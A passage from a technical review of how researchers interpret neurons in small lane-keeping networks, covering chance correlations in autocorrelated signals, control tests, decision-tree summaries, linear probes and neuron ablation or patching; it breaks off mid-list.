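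Doubling the frame rate would not lower the correlation expected by chance. There would be 3,200 frames, but the persistence from one frame to the next would rise from 0.99 to 0.995, so the effective sample size would still be 16. At a persistence of 0.99, extending the drive to 10 km of similar road would lower the expected correlation from 0.20 to 0.06.

A longer drive does not reduce chance correlation if the signals never return to an average level. The extreme case is a random walk, which has a persistence of 1. *Asymptotics of Yule's nonsense correlation for Ornstein-Uhlenbeck paths* (2021) explains that the correlation between two unrelated random walks remains spread over the whole range from −1 to 1, however long the recording.

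### Smooth networks have a higher chance level

Farsang and Grosu treat the smooth activity of LTC and LRC neurons as an advantage, but smoothness also raises the correlation that would appear by chance. On a road with a persistence of 0.99, this chance correlation would average 0.08 for unrelated neurons with a persistence of 0.9 and 0.20 for those with a persistence of 0.99. The raw scores of smooth and jittery networks are therefore not directly comparable.

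Subtracting the chance level from each score would overcorrect, because chance systematically raises the measured correlation only for neurons with little or no relation to the road. For a neuron that follows the road, chance can raise or lower it. Suppose 12 of 19 neurons have a correlation of 0.9 with the road and the other 7 are unrelated to it. Without chance correlations, the score would be 0.57. With them, it would be about 0.60 for a jittery network and 0.64 for a smooth one, a difference of 0.04 rather than 0.12.

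In the two main comparisons, the LTC and LRC networks scored between 0.64 and 0.77, well above all the chance levels in the table. But those levels are averages, and a single drive can score higher. At a persistence of 0.995, 19 neurons unrelated to the road and independent of one another would usually score between about 0.18 and 0.38. If the 19 neurons were near-copies of one another, they would all match the road by chance at the same time, and the score would reach 0.65 in roughly 7% of drives.

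To find out how far the published scores exceed chance, researchers would have to measure the autocorrelation of every neuron and of the reference, and how strongly the neurons correlate with one another. They would need the autocorrelation at more than one delay, because a winding road does not behave like a first-order series. *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series* uses a version of the variance formula that includes the measured autocorrelation at every delay. The reference would also have to be the road's curvature, not the network's predictions.

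### What happened in neuroscience

Neuroscientists face much the same problem when they record an animal's neurons during a task and look for ones whose activity follows some quantity. One such quantity is the action value, the reward the animal expects from a particular action. Many studies had reported neurons representing action values in the striatum, a region deep in the brain. *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* (Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein, 2018) tested the standard analysis on simulated neurons.

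In a simulated task, a learner chose repeatedly between two actions whose chances of reward changed between blocks of trials. The standard analysis counted a neuron as representing an action value if its activity was significantly related to exactly one of the two values. It identified 42% of the simulated neurons that did represent an action value. But it also wrongly counted 42% of neurons whose firing rates followed a random walk unrelated to the task, when the significance threshold implied about 10%.

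Real neurons gave similar results. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein paired recordings from unrelated experiments with the simulated action values. The analysis wrongly identified 36% of 89 neurons from a monkey's motor cortex and 23% of 39 neurons from the auditory cortex of rats as related to those values. Doubling the number of blocks did not reduce the false identifications. Adding trials lets a weaker relationship count as significant but does not weaken a random walk's accidental relationships enough to offset this.

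They then reanalysed earlier recordings from the basal ganglia of rats, a group of regions that includes the striatum. When they required each neuron to follow the action values of its own session more closely than those of other sessions, the share of apparent action-value neurons fell from 32% to 3.6%. Some of the excluded neurons may still have been genuine, because the stricter test found only 29% of the simulated action-value neurons. A later paper, *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, defends the existence of these signals but accepts that slow fluctuations make them hard to demonstrate.

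Meijer (2021), in *Neurons in the mouse brain correlate with cryptocurrency price*, correlated neural activity with the price of Bitcoin, which the mice could not represent. He used public recordings of 40,010 neurons in 58 mice, averaged each neuron's firing over one-minute intervals, and compared it with the price at the time. The correlation was significant for 70.5% of the neurons, and for 34.7% after a strict correction for the number of tests. When he replaced the price with random numbers, the uncorrected share was 4.9%, close to the 5% expected by chance. When he filtered out the slow trends in the price, far fewer neurons correlated with it.

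Shuffling the data and using standard significance tests do not solve this problem. Meijer shuffled the price into random order to estimate the chance level, but 41.5% of neurons still passed, because shuffling removes the slow changes that cause the problem. Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, simulated ten slowly drifting neurons over 200 trials and used them to predict an unrelated behaviour. A standard significance test gave a false positive in all 1,000 simulations.

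### Three training runs and 57 neurons

Each of Farsang and Grosu's scores summarises 57 neurons, 19 from each of three training runs, but these are not 57 independent observations. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* makes the same point about neurons recorded at the same time in a brain.

In a lane-keeping network, all 19 neurons receive features from the same convolutional layers, and training adjusts them jointly from one set of random starting weights. If a few neurons already follow the bends well enough to steer the car, training is less likely to make the others follow them too. A lucky or unlucky training run can therefore affect all 19 correlations.

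A standard formula for grouped data shows how much this matters. Let $c$ be the share of the variation in the neurons' absolute correlations that comes from differences between networks of the same type. The effective number of observations is then

$$\frac{57}{1+18c}$$

If networks of the same type do not differ, $c$ is 0 and the effective number of observations is 57. It falls to about 20 with $c=0.1$, about 6 with $c=0.5$, and 3 with $c=1$. Once $c$ exceeds 0.05, the number is closer to 3 than to 57. The papers do not report $c$, so it is safest to treat each training run as one observation.

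More training runs would reduce this uncertainty, but they would not protect against coincidences in the road. In the forest example, every network with a darkness-sensitive neuron would show the same match, because they would all drive past the same trees.

### Controls for a lane-keeping network

Researchers can test for accidental matches by changing one part of the comparison and recomputing the score. Most of these controls need a reference from outside the network, such as the human driver's recorded curvature. If the reference were the network's own predictions, the real activity would score higher than time-shifted activity even if the network ignored the road. Neither Farsang and colleagues nor Farsang and Grosu report scores for time-shifted activity, activity from another road, surrogate signals or untrained networks. No other lane-keeping study seems to have used these controls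 on such a score.

**Time-shifted activity.** This control compares the road with what the neurons were doing earlier or later in the same drive. With 1,600 frames, Harris's linear shift test could work as follows:

1. Take the middle 650 frames of the road's curvature.
2. Compute the score with the neurons' activity in the same frames.
3. Compute it again with activity from 25, 50, 75 and so on up to 475 frames earlier, and then with activity from the same distances later. This gives 38 shifted scores.
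4. Accept the match at the 5% level only if the unshifted score is higher than all 38.

The steps are 25 frames long because a smooth signal hardly changes over a single frame. In Harris's simulations, a test with the same number of shifts wrongly reported a relationship less than 3% of the time. The test rules out matches that arise only because both signals change slowly, but it requires at least one signal to have no start-to-end trend that recurs in every drive. The road's curvature would fail this condition if, for example, every test route began on a motorway and ended on a mountain road. Moving the end of the recording round to the beginning would save data, but it creates a sudden jump where the two ends meet, and Harris found that this produces many more false positives.

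**Activity from a different road.** In this test, researchers record one network on several roads and pair its activity on each road with the curvature of another. If the neurons respond to bends, the correct pairings should score higher than nearly all the wrong ones. Harris recommends at least five sessions, which can be paired in 120 ways. Meijer's version used prices from other dates, and it reduced the share of neurons with significant correlations from 70.5% to 5.6%.

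This control would probably expose the forest neuron, because on other roads the trees would stand beside left bends, right bends and straights alike. It also removes patterns common to all drives, such as activity that settles slowly after the start. Farsang and Grosu saved the neurons' activity during their simulator tests, so adding the control might take little extra work. But one summer drive and one winter drive allow only two pairings.

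Harris found a related method even more reliable, but the experimenter must generate one of the signals at random. In a simulator that can build roads, researchers could let the network drive one random road and compare the network's activity with the curvature of a thousand others from the same generator. VISTA replays recorded roads, so researchers using it would have to choose stretches at random from a large collection.

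A surrogate is an artificial signal that is as smooth as a neuron's activity but has no connection to the road. Researchers would measure each neuron's persistence, generate perhaps 1,000 random series with that persistence, and correlate them with the road. The climate study *Tropical volcanoes synchronize eastern Canada with Northern Hemisphere millennial temperature variability* used the same method, with 1,000 series for each of its original records.

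This gives each network its own chance level, which is necessary for comparing smooth and jittery types. The surrogates should also correlate with one another as the real neurons do. Otherwise their average will vary too little from one set to the next, and the real score will look more unusual than it is. Surrogates that match only the persistence of the real activity may also lack its slow trends.

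An untrained network with random weights cannot keep a car on the road, but it can process the images from a trained network's drive. Its neurons' activity will vary with those images, which change with the bends, so its score may be well above the level for unrelated signals. This control measures how much of the trained network's score comes from the camera images and the neurons' equation alone. If an untrained LTC network scored 0.50, for example, a trained network's score of 0.66 would be much weaker evidence of learning than it seems. Researchers could also keep the trained convolutional layers and randomise only the 19 recurrent neurons, which would show whether training those neurons had added anything to the score.

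Testing a network on roads that were absent from its training data rules out a match that depends on memorising a particular route. Held-out roads also help when researchers choose something after seeing the results, such as the best time lag or the most striking neuron, because they can make the choice on one road and test it on another.

Holding out part of the same drive does not rule out chance correlations. When Harris fitted his predictions on some trials and tested them on others chosen at random, the unrelated neurons still appeared to predict behaviour in every simulation. When he used continuous blocks of trials instead, they appeared to predict it in 54% of simulations for a behaviour that switched between two states, and in 92% for one that drifted gradually.

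Lane-keeping studies have at least partly used this last control. Farsang and colleagues say they ran their closed-loop tests on unknown trajectories, and Farsang and Grosu divided their recordings into training, validation and test sets. But VISTA creates new trajectories from recorded roads, so a network can be tested on a new trajectory along a road it has already seen.

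## Relating neurons to the car's position and heading

A correlation with curvature does not show whether a neuron follows the car's lateral offset or heading error. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022) therefore compared hidden neurons with several driving variables at once in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, which also appeared as *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations*. The main variables were the car's speed $v$, its lateral offset $d$, its heading error $\mu$, the road's curvature $\kappa$ and a quantity $\delta$ they call heading. In a bicycle model, $\delta$ usually stands for the front-wheel angle, and the small values in their results fit a steering angle better than a compass direction.

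The researchers trained six types of network in VISTA with guided policy learning, on about 200,000 pairs of images and control commands. The networks controlled the car's speed as well as its steering. The researchers studied a layer of eight neurons in each network, which in the NCP were the command neurons. Each network then drove 100 runs of about ten seconds each.

### Fitting a decision tree to a neuron

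A decision tree predicts a quantity through a series of yes-or-no conditions. Wang and colleagues fitted a separate tree to each neuron:

1. Record the driving variables and the neuron's activity at every time step.
2. Try every variable and threshold, and divide the time steps into the two groups that best separate high activity from low. If the groups contain $n_L$ and $n_R$ time steps and have average activities $m_L$ and $m_R$, the best division has the largest value of

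$$\frac{n_L\,n_R}{n_L+n_R}\,(m_L-m_R)^2$$

3. Divide each group again in the same way, up to three levels deep. Every final group must contain at least 10% of the time steps, and the researchers prune divisions that improve the prediction too little.
4. Collect the conditions that lead to each final group into a rule.

For the NCP's neuron 5, the result is five rules. The units are presumably metres, radians and metres per second.

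| Rule | Offset | Heading error | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | up to −0.15 | any | up to 7.65 |
| 2 | up to −0.15 | any | above 7.65 |
| 3 | −0.15 to 0.04 | up to 0.06 | any |
| 4 | above 0.04 | up to 0.06 | any |
| 5 | above −0.15 | above 0.06 | any |

None of the NCP's eight trees contains a condition on curvature, while five of the eight trees for an ordinary fully connected network do. This seems at odds with the NCPs of Farsang and colleagues, whose neurons had an average correlation of about 0.65 with the road. But three of the NCP's trees use $\delta$. If $\delta$ is the steering angle, it follows the curvature closely in good driving, so adding curvature to a tree that already uses $\delta$ would improve the tree little. A variable's absence from a tree is therefore weak evidence that the neuron does not respond to it.

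The 10% minimum also hides rare behaviour. The runs contain at most 10,000 time steps, so each rule must cover about 1,000 of them. If a neuron becomes active only when the car is about to leave its lane, and this happens in 3% of the time steps, the tree has to group those moments with ordinary driving.

A car's exact offset is not available on the road, so the researchers also trained a second tree to infer the rule from the neuron's activity alone. Of the inferred rule's conditions, 60% were true of the car for the NCP and 62% for the best network type. Guessing would be right about half the time for a condition that divides the drive evenly, so one neuron's activity gives only a rough idea of the car's state.

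### Measuring whether neurons have separate roles

Wang and colleagues call a network disentangled if each neuron corresponds to one strategy, such as correcting a drift to the left. They measure disentanglement in three ways.

**Variance within rules** is how much a neuron's activity varies while one of its rules applies, averaged over rules and neurons. A low value means neurons respond consistently in the same situation.

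**The mutual information gap** measures whether one neuron stands out as the best indicator of a rule. For rule $P$, let $A$ be the neuron whose activity gives the most information about whether the rule applies, and $B$ the runner-up. The gap is

$$\frac{I(A;P)-\tilde I(B;P)}{H(P)}$$

where $I$ is mutual information and $H(P)$ is the uncertainty about whether the rule applies. The tilde marks a correction for rules that tend to apply at the same time. It subtracts the information that $P$ shares with the rule that $B$ matches best. If $P$ applies half the time, $H(P)$ is 1 bit. With 0.7 bits from $A$ and 0.3 from $B$, the gap is 0.4 before the correction. If $B$'s best-matching rule shares 0.1 bits with $P$, the corrected gap is 0.5. The network's score is the average over all rules.

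**Modularity** measures whether a neuron carries information about only one rule. If a neuron carries 0.8 bits of information about its best-matching rule and 0.2 bits about each of the others, its modularity is $1-(0.2/0.8)^2$, or 0.94. The squaring keeps most values close to 1, so modularity differs little between the networks.

| Network | Variance within rules | Information gap | Modularity | Rules per neuron | Path driven without a crash |
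|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.0124 | 0.135 | 0.970 | 4.88 | 100% |
| GRU | 0.0158 | 0.161 | 0.980 | 3.88 | 92% |
| LSTM | 0.0172 | 0.195 | 0.985 | 4.25 | 100% |
| ODE-RNN | 0.0151 | 0.159 | 0.977 | 5.25 | 42% |
| CfC | 0.0191 | 0.139 | 0.968 | 5.50 | 99% |
| NCP | 0.0068 | 0.390 | 0.977 | 4.12 | 100% |

The ODE-RNN combines a differential equation with ordinary recurrent updates, and the CfC replaces the LTC's equation with a formula that needs no solver.

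The NCP's information gap is twice the next largest, but the driving table doesn't show how much the results varied between training runs. For a simpler task, balancing a pendulum, the researchers averaged five runs, and the NCP's lead was smaller (0.365 against 0.306 for the ODE-RNN). When they raised the minimum group size from 10% to 20% of the data, the fully connected network had a larger gap than the NCP.

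A large gap doesn't imply good driving either. The ODE-RNN crashed often, yet its gap is almost the same as the GRU's. The rules come from the neurons' own trees, so the measure is higher when neurons behave differently from one another, whether or not the differences help steer the car. The correction can also hide duplicates. If neurons $A$ and $B$ are exact copies and $P$ is the rule that both match best, the correction removes all of $B$'s information, and $A$ appears to be the only neuron that follows $P$.

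Wang and colleagues also tested whether the rules help people. Ten participants saw a camera image and the rules inferred from the neurons, then tried to pick the network's steering angle over a random angle in the opposite direction. They were right 65% of the time for the NCP and 60% for the other networks, a difference smaller than the spread of either result. For the NCP, however, they considered the rules helpful in 97% of cases. Wang and colleagues did not test participants with the image alone, so some of the correct answers may have come from looking at the road.

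### The offset–heading plane

A phase portrait shows the car's state in finer detail than a tree, which divides it into a few boxes. Wang and colleagues plot lateral offset against heading error, so each moment of a drive is a point on the plane. They divide the plane into small cells and colour each cell by the neuron's average activity when the car was in that state. An arrow in each cell shows how offset and heading error changed next, on average. If the network steers well, the arrows lead towards the centre of the plot, where both errors are zero.

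The finding that an NCP neuron has finer control when the car is right of the lane centre comes from one of these portraits, in which the neuron's activity distinguishes more situations on the right than on the left. The arrows show controlled movement, but that movement results from the whole network's steering, so the portrait does not show how much this neuron contributes.

Averaging can also mislead. If the car usually runs wide to the right in left bends, a neuron that responds to left bends will appear to respond to offset. Separate portraits for left bends, right bends and straights would reveal this.

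### Removing one neuron at a time

Wang and colleagues removed each of the NCP's eight command neurons in turn to find out which ones the driving depended on. The intact network drove the whole path without crashing.

| Neuron removed | Variables in its tree | Path driven without a crash |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $\delta$, heading error | 24% |
| 1 | heading error | 7% |
| 2 | $\delta$, heading error | 9% |
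| 3 | speed, offset | 100% |
| 4 | speed | 97% |
| 5 | offset, heading error, speed | 29% |
| 6 | $\delta$, speed, heading error, offset | 3% |
| 7 | none | 100% |

The researchers had suspected from the trees that neurons 3, 4 and 7 mattered little. The prediction is impressive if they chose these three before seeing any results, because three neurons picked at random would have only a 1 in 56 chance of being the three whose removal did the least harm. It is better evidence than any of the colour maps that a neuron's role can be read from its activity.

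A neuron may still be useful even if removing it did no harm. Neurons 3 and 4 both follow speed, so either might compensate for the loss of the other, and the table covers only single removals. The network also commands speed, which the crash measure may not reflect.

If removing a neuron makes the car drive worse, the network depends on that neuron's output, but not necessarily for information about heading or offset. The car may crash because the removal puts the remaining neurons into a state that never occurs in normal driving.

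Neuron 5 illustrates what a correlation with curvature can miss. Wang and colleagues report neither that correlation nor the neuron's activity under each rule, so the example below uses invented activities and shares of time. It treats left as positive and omits the speed condition. The car in the example spends equal time on left bends, straights and right bends, and cuts corners slightly.

| Car's state | Activity | Left bends | Straights | Right bends |
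|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset up to −0.15 | −0.8 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Offset −0.15 to 0.04, heading error up to 0.06 | 0 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Offset above 0.04, heading error up to 0.06 | 0.5 | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Offset above −0.15, heading error above 0.06 | 0.9 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The neuron's average activity is 0.21 on left bends, 0.08 on straights and −0.05 on right bends. With left bends, straights and right bends coded as 1, 0 and −1, its correlation with the road is 0.20, about what two unrelated smooth signals can reach by chance. If the car did not cut corners, the correlation would be 0. The offset and heading error completely determine the neuron's activity in both cases. Such a neuron would lower the network's correlation score, even though removing the real neuron 5 caused the car to crash over most of the path.

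### Reading a variable from many neurons with a probe

Information about offset may be spread over several neurons, with no single one following it closely. A linear probe can find such information because it estimates one variable from all the neurons together:

$$\hat d_t = b+\sum_i w_i\,x_{i,t}$$

Researchers leave the driving network unchanged and choose the weights $w_i$ and the constant $b$ so that the estimate $\hat d_t$ is as close as possible to the true offset. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) traces this method, called linear probing, to Alain and Bengio (2016), who used it to measure how well image classes could be separated at successive layers of a network. Later researchers used linear probes to find the board position inside a network that plays Othello.

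The probe has to be tested on drives that were not used to train it because, as in Harris's simulations, a test on random frames from the training drives would prove little. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) holds out whole driving logs when it probes sparse-autoencoder features for speed, acceleration and the driving command. It also lowers a representation's score if a classifier can identify the recorded scenario from the features.

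A probe's accuracy may reflect what the probe itself has learned more than what the network represents. A control task measures this by replacing the real variable with arbitrary labels. For lane keeping, researchers could assign a random number to every 10 m of road, train a probe to predict the numbers on one drive, and test it on a second drive along the same road. If the probe does nearly as well as it did for offset, it may be recognising places. *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the purpose of control tasks similarly when discussing probes of language models.

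The risk of fitting an unrelated signal by chance grows with the number of neurons. A probe fitted to 19 neurons using 1,600 independent measurements would explain only about 1% of the variance of an unrelated signal in its training data. But if the signals change so slowly that the frames provide only about 16 independent measurements, the probe could reproduce much of that signal.

An untrained network is a useful control here too. If a probe reads offset almost as well from it, training may have added little.

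Recent driving studies apply probes to larger networks than the 19-neuron controllers, and to other variables:

- *Speed in the Blind Spot* (2026) looks for the car's speed in six vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text. It compresses each layer's activity to 128 numbers and fits a separate probe to each layer. The probes for speed categories train on part of nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings, and face separate recordings in the test.
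- *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) probes for the car's own plan and for the network's predictions about surrounding vehicles. Among its predecessors it names Xiao and colleagues (2021), who probed the image-processing part of policies trained on expert driving.
- *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* reads the network's representations of other road users, the car itself and the map for signs of a coming failure, to give a warning during the drive.

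### Why a readable variable may go unused

A probe can find information that has no effect on the steering. Suppose two neurons have the activities

$$x_1=c+s,\qquad x_2=c-s$$

where $c$ is the curvature to command and $s$ is the car's speed, suitably scaled. The network's output is their average, $(x_1+x_2)/2=c$. A probe that calculates $(x_1-x_2)/2$ reads the speed perfectly, yet the two speed terms cancel in the output, so a change in $s$ alone would not alter the steering.

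Something similar may be true of the NCP. A probe could probably read speed well from neurons 3 and 4, but removing either neuron had little or no effect on crashes. *Speed in the Blind Spot* examines a related gap between what its probes can read about speed and what the models answer when asked about it.

A probe that reliably detects when the car is drifting can trigger a warning even if the network does not use that information to steer. But to explain why the network steered as it did, researchers need evidence that the information affects the steering command.

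### Controllers built as trees

Wang and colleagues use trees to approximate neurons in a network that steers the car. In *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (Paleja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) and *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving* (Paleja, Niu and colleagues, 2022), the tree is itself the controller. Each condition in the tree compares one variable with a threshold, and each path ends at a leaf, where a short linear formula gives the steering angle. For example, if the car is more than 0.2 m left of centre, the controller might steer right in proportion to the offset and the heading error.

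Such trees are hard to train because a yes-or-no condition has no slope for an optimiser to follow. Paleja and colleagues use the hard condition to calculate the steering, but the slope of a smooth curve to adjust the weights. They train by reinforcement learning, in which the controller tries actions and receives a reward for good driving. For lane keeping, they used trees with 16 leaves and repeated the training five times. The ± values are standard errors.

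| Controller | Parameters | Lane-keeping reward |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, one fixed angle per leaf | 61 | 374 ± 56 |
| Tree, 1 variable per leaf | 93 | 438 ± 7 |
| Tree, 2 variables per leaf | 125 | 459 ± 6 |
| Tree, all 12 variables per leaf | 253 | 477 ± 3 |
| Small neural network | 127 | 475 ± 6 |
| Large neural network | 69,377 | 478 ± 7 |

With two variables per leaf, the tree earns about 4% less reward than the large network. It matches the network only when each leaf uses all 12 variables, which makes the formulas harder to follow. The small neural network performs as well as the large one, so the tree's advantage in lane keeping is its readability rather than its small number of parameters.

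The tree makes some checks much easier. Each leaf covers a known range of every variable, so an engineer can calculate the smallest and largest steering angle it can produce. The work grows in proportion to the size of the tree and the number of variables. Participants in a 34-person study also calculated a tree's output faster and more accurately than a neural network's, although the task was highway driving.

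Readable rules can still lead to unsafe driving. In a simulation of the I-94 motorway in Michigan, one four-leaf tree led to 30 attempted unsafe lane changes in ten runs, while another with an extra variable per leaf led to none.

Paleja and colleagues also trained a tree with soft conditions and made them hard only after training. Its lane-keeping reward then fell from 465 to about −43,500. A readable approximation can thus drive very differently from the original. This is a reason for caution about trees that were fitted to neurons after training and never used to steer a car.

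The lane-keeping trees skip the most opaque part of the camera-based task, estimating the car's position and heading from images, because the simulator supplies both as numbers. A car with only a camera would need another network to estimate position and heading, and an engineer could not find that network's errors by reading the tree.

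## Changing a neuron and measuring the effect on the path

An engineer can read the conditions in a decision tree to work out how the steering would change if the car were 0.2 m further left, but a neural network has no such conditions. To find out how one of its neurons affects the steering, researchers change the neuron's value and compare the result with a run in which they left it alone. They call this an intervention.

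Recording a neuron's activity cannot show whether the neuron affects the car's path, because the activity and the steering command both depend on the camera image. Suppose two neurons have identical activity throughout a drive, but only the first has a connection to the output. A probe could read the road's curvature equally well from either. If a researcher holds the first neuron at a constant value, the car stops following bends, but holding the second constant does not change the car's path.

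*Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026), a study of networks that solve route-planning problems, uses a probe to test whether information is present and then an intervention to test whether the network relies on it. One precedent is work on the chess program Leela Chess Zero. A probe could read the best move several turns ahead from the program's hidden activity, and interventions confirmed that its choice of move depended on this information in some positions.

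### Effects on the command and on the path

Researchers can measure an intervention in open loop, as a change in the steering command on recorded images, or in closed loop, as a change in the car's path. The two can rank neurons in opposite orders. Suppose a network commands

$$\kappa_{\text{cmd}}=\kappa_{\text{road}}-0.004\,y-0.13\,\theta$$

with one neuron supplying each term. Here $y$ is the lateral offset in metres and $\theta$ the heading error in radians, with left as positive. The car again has 0.75 m to spare on each side.

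Removing the curvature neuron has a large open-loop effect. On a gentle left bend with a radius of 400 m, the command for a centred car drops from 0.0025 per metre to 0. In closed loop, however, the car runs wide and the offset neuron responds. The car settles where the offset term supplies the missing 0.0025, which is 0.63 m right of the middle and still inside the lane. (On a bend with a radius of 100 m it would need 2.5 m, so it would leave the lane.)

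In open loop, removing the offset neuron changes the command by only 0.0004 per metre if the recorded car is typically 0.1 m from the middle. But suppose a slightly misaligned wheel pulls the real car left by 0.0005 per metre. The intact network holds the car 0.125 m off centre. Without the offset neuron, the car keeps a heading error of about 0.004 radians, so it moves sideways by 4 mm for every metre it drives and leaves the lane after about 200 m.

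### Zeroing, averaging and scaling

Ablation, the simplest intervention, removes a neuron by holding its value at zero. Zero is not always a neutral value, though. Take a simplified version of neuron A from the worked example of the correlation score. Its activity is 0.5 on straights, 0.1 in a left bend of radius 100 m and 0.9 in a right bend of the same radius. If this neuron alone sets the steering through $\kappa_{\text{cmd}}=0.0125-0.025\,x$, the interventions have the following effects on the command:

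| Neuron's activity | Straight | Left bend | Right bend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0 | 0.010 | −0.010 |
| Held at zero | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| Held at its average, 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Multiplied by 1.5 | −0.006 | 0.009 | −0.021 |
| Deviation from average multiplied by 1.5 | 0 | 0.015 | −0.015 |

With the neuron at zero, the car turns left everywhere, even on a straight, and crashes. Zeroing a neuron that always stayed at 0.5 would cause the same crash, although such a neuron carries no information about the road. The crash therefore shows that the network needed the neuron's usual value, which may have been a constant.

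In LTC and LRC networks, a connection still has a strength of $g_{ji}\,S(b_{ji})$ when the sending neuron's activity is zero. This is half the maximum if $b_{ji}=0$. To silence the neuron, researchers have to set the strengths of its outgoing connections to zero, rather than its activity. In an LTC this also makes the receiving neurons slower, because the connection strengths also speed up their leak.

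In a recurrent network, a neuron can affect the output directly or through other neurons. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) isolates the indirect effect in networks that determine where to stop along a track. The researchers zeroed what one neuron sent to the other neurons, left its connections to the output intact, and measured how far the most likely stopping point moved.

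Holding a neuron at its average avoids the problem with zero, because it removes the variation and keeps the baseline. *Driving the Wrong Way* calls this activation patching. The term more often means copying a value from another run, as in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), where the effect of a patch is

$$M(a\leftarrow a_{\text{clean}})-M(a_{\text{corrupt}})$$

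Here $M$ is a measure of the output. The second term is $M$ in an ordinary run on one input, and the first is $M$ when the researchers repeat that run with one internal value $a$ copied from a run on the other input.

For lane keeping, researchers could simulate a straight road twice, once with the car centred and once with it 0.5 m too far left. Suppose the steering commands are 0 and −0.002 per metre. If copying one neuron's value from the second run into the first changes the command from 0 to −0.0005, that neuron alone transfers a quarter of the correction. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) reports the effects of its patches on robot trajectories as fractions of this kind. The two runs should differ only in the variable of interest. If the second run came from another road, the copied value would also include the neuron's response to the trees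 and light there.

Exact patching needs an extra run for every value tested, which is easy with 19 neurons but takes a lot of computation in large networks. Driving the Wrong Way therefore first estimates the effect of patching each unit by multiplying the slope of the output with respect to that unit by the unit's distance from its average. It then patches only the most promising units.

Scaling a neuron's activity up or down shows whether the steering responds in proportion. A neuron that controls how sharply the car turns should tighten the bends a little at a factor of 1.1 and more at 1.3. As the table shows, multiplying the activity also shifts the steering on straights, whereas scaling its deviation from the average does not. Both methods can produce values that the neuron never takes in driving, such as the −0.1 for the left bend in the last row, which is below the neuron's normal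 range of 0.1 to 0.9.

### Redundant neurons and impossible values

If removing a neuron does no harm, another neuron may be compensating for it. This may have happened in *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations*, where Wang and colleagues removed two speed neurons one at a time. To check for this, researchers have to remove neurons together. A 19-neuron network has 171 pairs and 969 groups of three, so testing them all in a simulator is feasible.

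Larger networks have too many combinations for this. *Ablation of a Robot's Brain* (2018) instead divides one layer of a wire-following robot's network into ten groups of neurons. The researchers removed one group at a time and compared the outputs on 24 images of wires with those of the intact network. If a group handled left turns, removing it should mostly change the outputs for wires that turn left.

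The opposite error is to conclude from a crash that the neuron was important. Piazzesi, Hong and Ceccarelli (2022) give an example in *Attacks and Faults Injection in Self-Driving Agents on the Carla Simulator*, although they were studying software faults, not the function of neurons. Their network plans points for the car to drive through, and a separate controller steers towards them. They overwrote randomly chosen neurons in the image-processing layers with random values at every step of a closed-loop drive through a simulated town.

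| Overwritten | Range of random values | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 96 of 120 |
| One neuron | −1,000 to 1,000 | 4 of 20 |
| One neuron | −10,000 to 10,000 | 0 of 20 |
| One neuron in every layer | −50 to 50 | 5 of 20 |
| One neuron in every layer | −100 to 100 | 0 of 20 |

A large enough value in any neuron can overwhelm the values computed after it, so the resulting change in the path doesn't show that the neuron is essential for driving. Less extreme changes can have the same problem, even when the new value is within the neuron's own range, because the combination of neuron values may be impossible. For example, one neuron might indicate a sharp left bend while the other 18 indicate a straight road.

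Limiting the changes to recorded values helps with the first problem but not the second. Researchers can also apply changes of the same size to other neurons and check whether the driving worsens as much. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, recommends control interventions on unrelated hidden states for this reason.

A neuron may also have several functions, in which case removing it disrupts all of them. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports that removing one direction in a language model's hidden activity destroyed its handling of unrelated categories as well as the intended one. The paper's alternative is to intervene only while a neuron's activity is in the range linked to the function of interest. For a lane-keeping neuron, this might mean changing only the values it takes in left bends.

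### Few networks have driven with neurons removed

Researchers rarely remove individual neurons in closed-loop driving tests. This is easy to miss because "ablation" can also mean removing other parts of a system. In *Lao Siji* (2026), a closed-loop study of the driver-assistance software openpilot, the ablations leave out parts of the training procedure and of the software that runs the network. Hasani and colleagues switched off LSTM cells in *Response Characterization for Auditing Cell Dynamics in Long Short-term Memory Networks*, but not in driving networks.

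No study seems to have removed single neurons from the 19-neuron networks that have published correlation scores and then let the altered networks drive. The closest work on an NCP of that size changes the network's inputs rather than its neurons.

### Shifting the inputs of a neural circuit policy

Driving researchers have been changing networks' inputs for longer than they have been changing neurons. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning* (2017) tested saliency maps for the steering network PilotNet by shifting parts of the camera image sideways. The highlighted pixels did influence the steering, since shifting only the highlighted objects changed the steering angle nearly as much as shifting the whole image, while shifting only the background had a much smaller effect.

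Bairouk, Maras and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Latent Pathways*, intervened one stage later, on the numbers that enter the NCP. They replaced the usual convolutional features with a variational autoencoder. Its encoder compresses each image into 32 numbers, called latent variables, and its decoder rebuilds the image from them. The encoder also gives each variable a standard deviation $\sigma$, which expresses how precisely the image determines it. A 19-neuron NCP turns the latent variables into a steering command. The researchers trained all the parts together on five hours of recordings from the 2020 car study.

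They then tested one latent variable at a time:

1. Raise the variable by $2\sigma$ in one copy and lower it by $2\sigma$ in another, leaving the other 31 unchanged.
2. Decode both copies into images and subtract one image from the other. Keep the 10% of pixels that differ most, and use an image-labelling network to identify what they show, such as a road or a car.
3. Pass both copies and the original to the NCP, which gives the steering predictions $\hat y^{+}$, $\hat y^{-}$ and $\hat y^{0}$.
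4. Calculate the variable's impact score:

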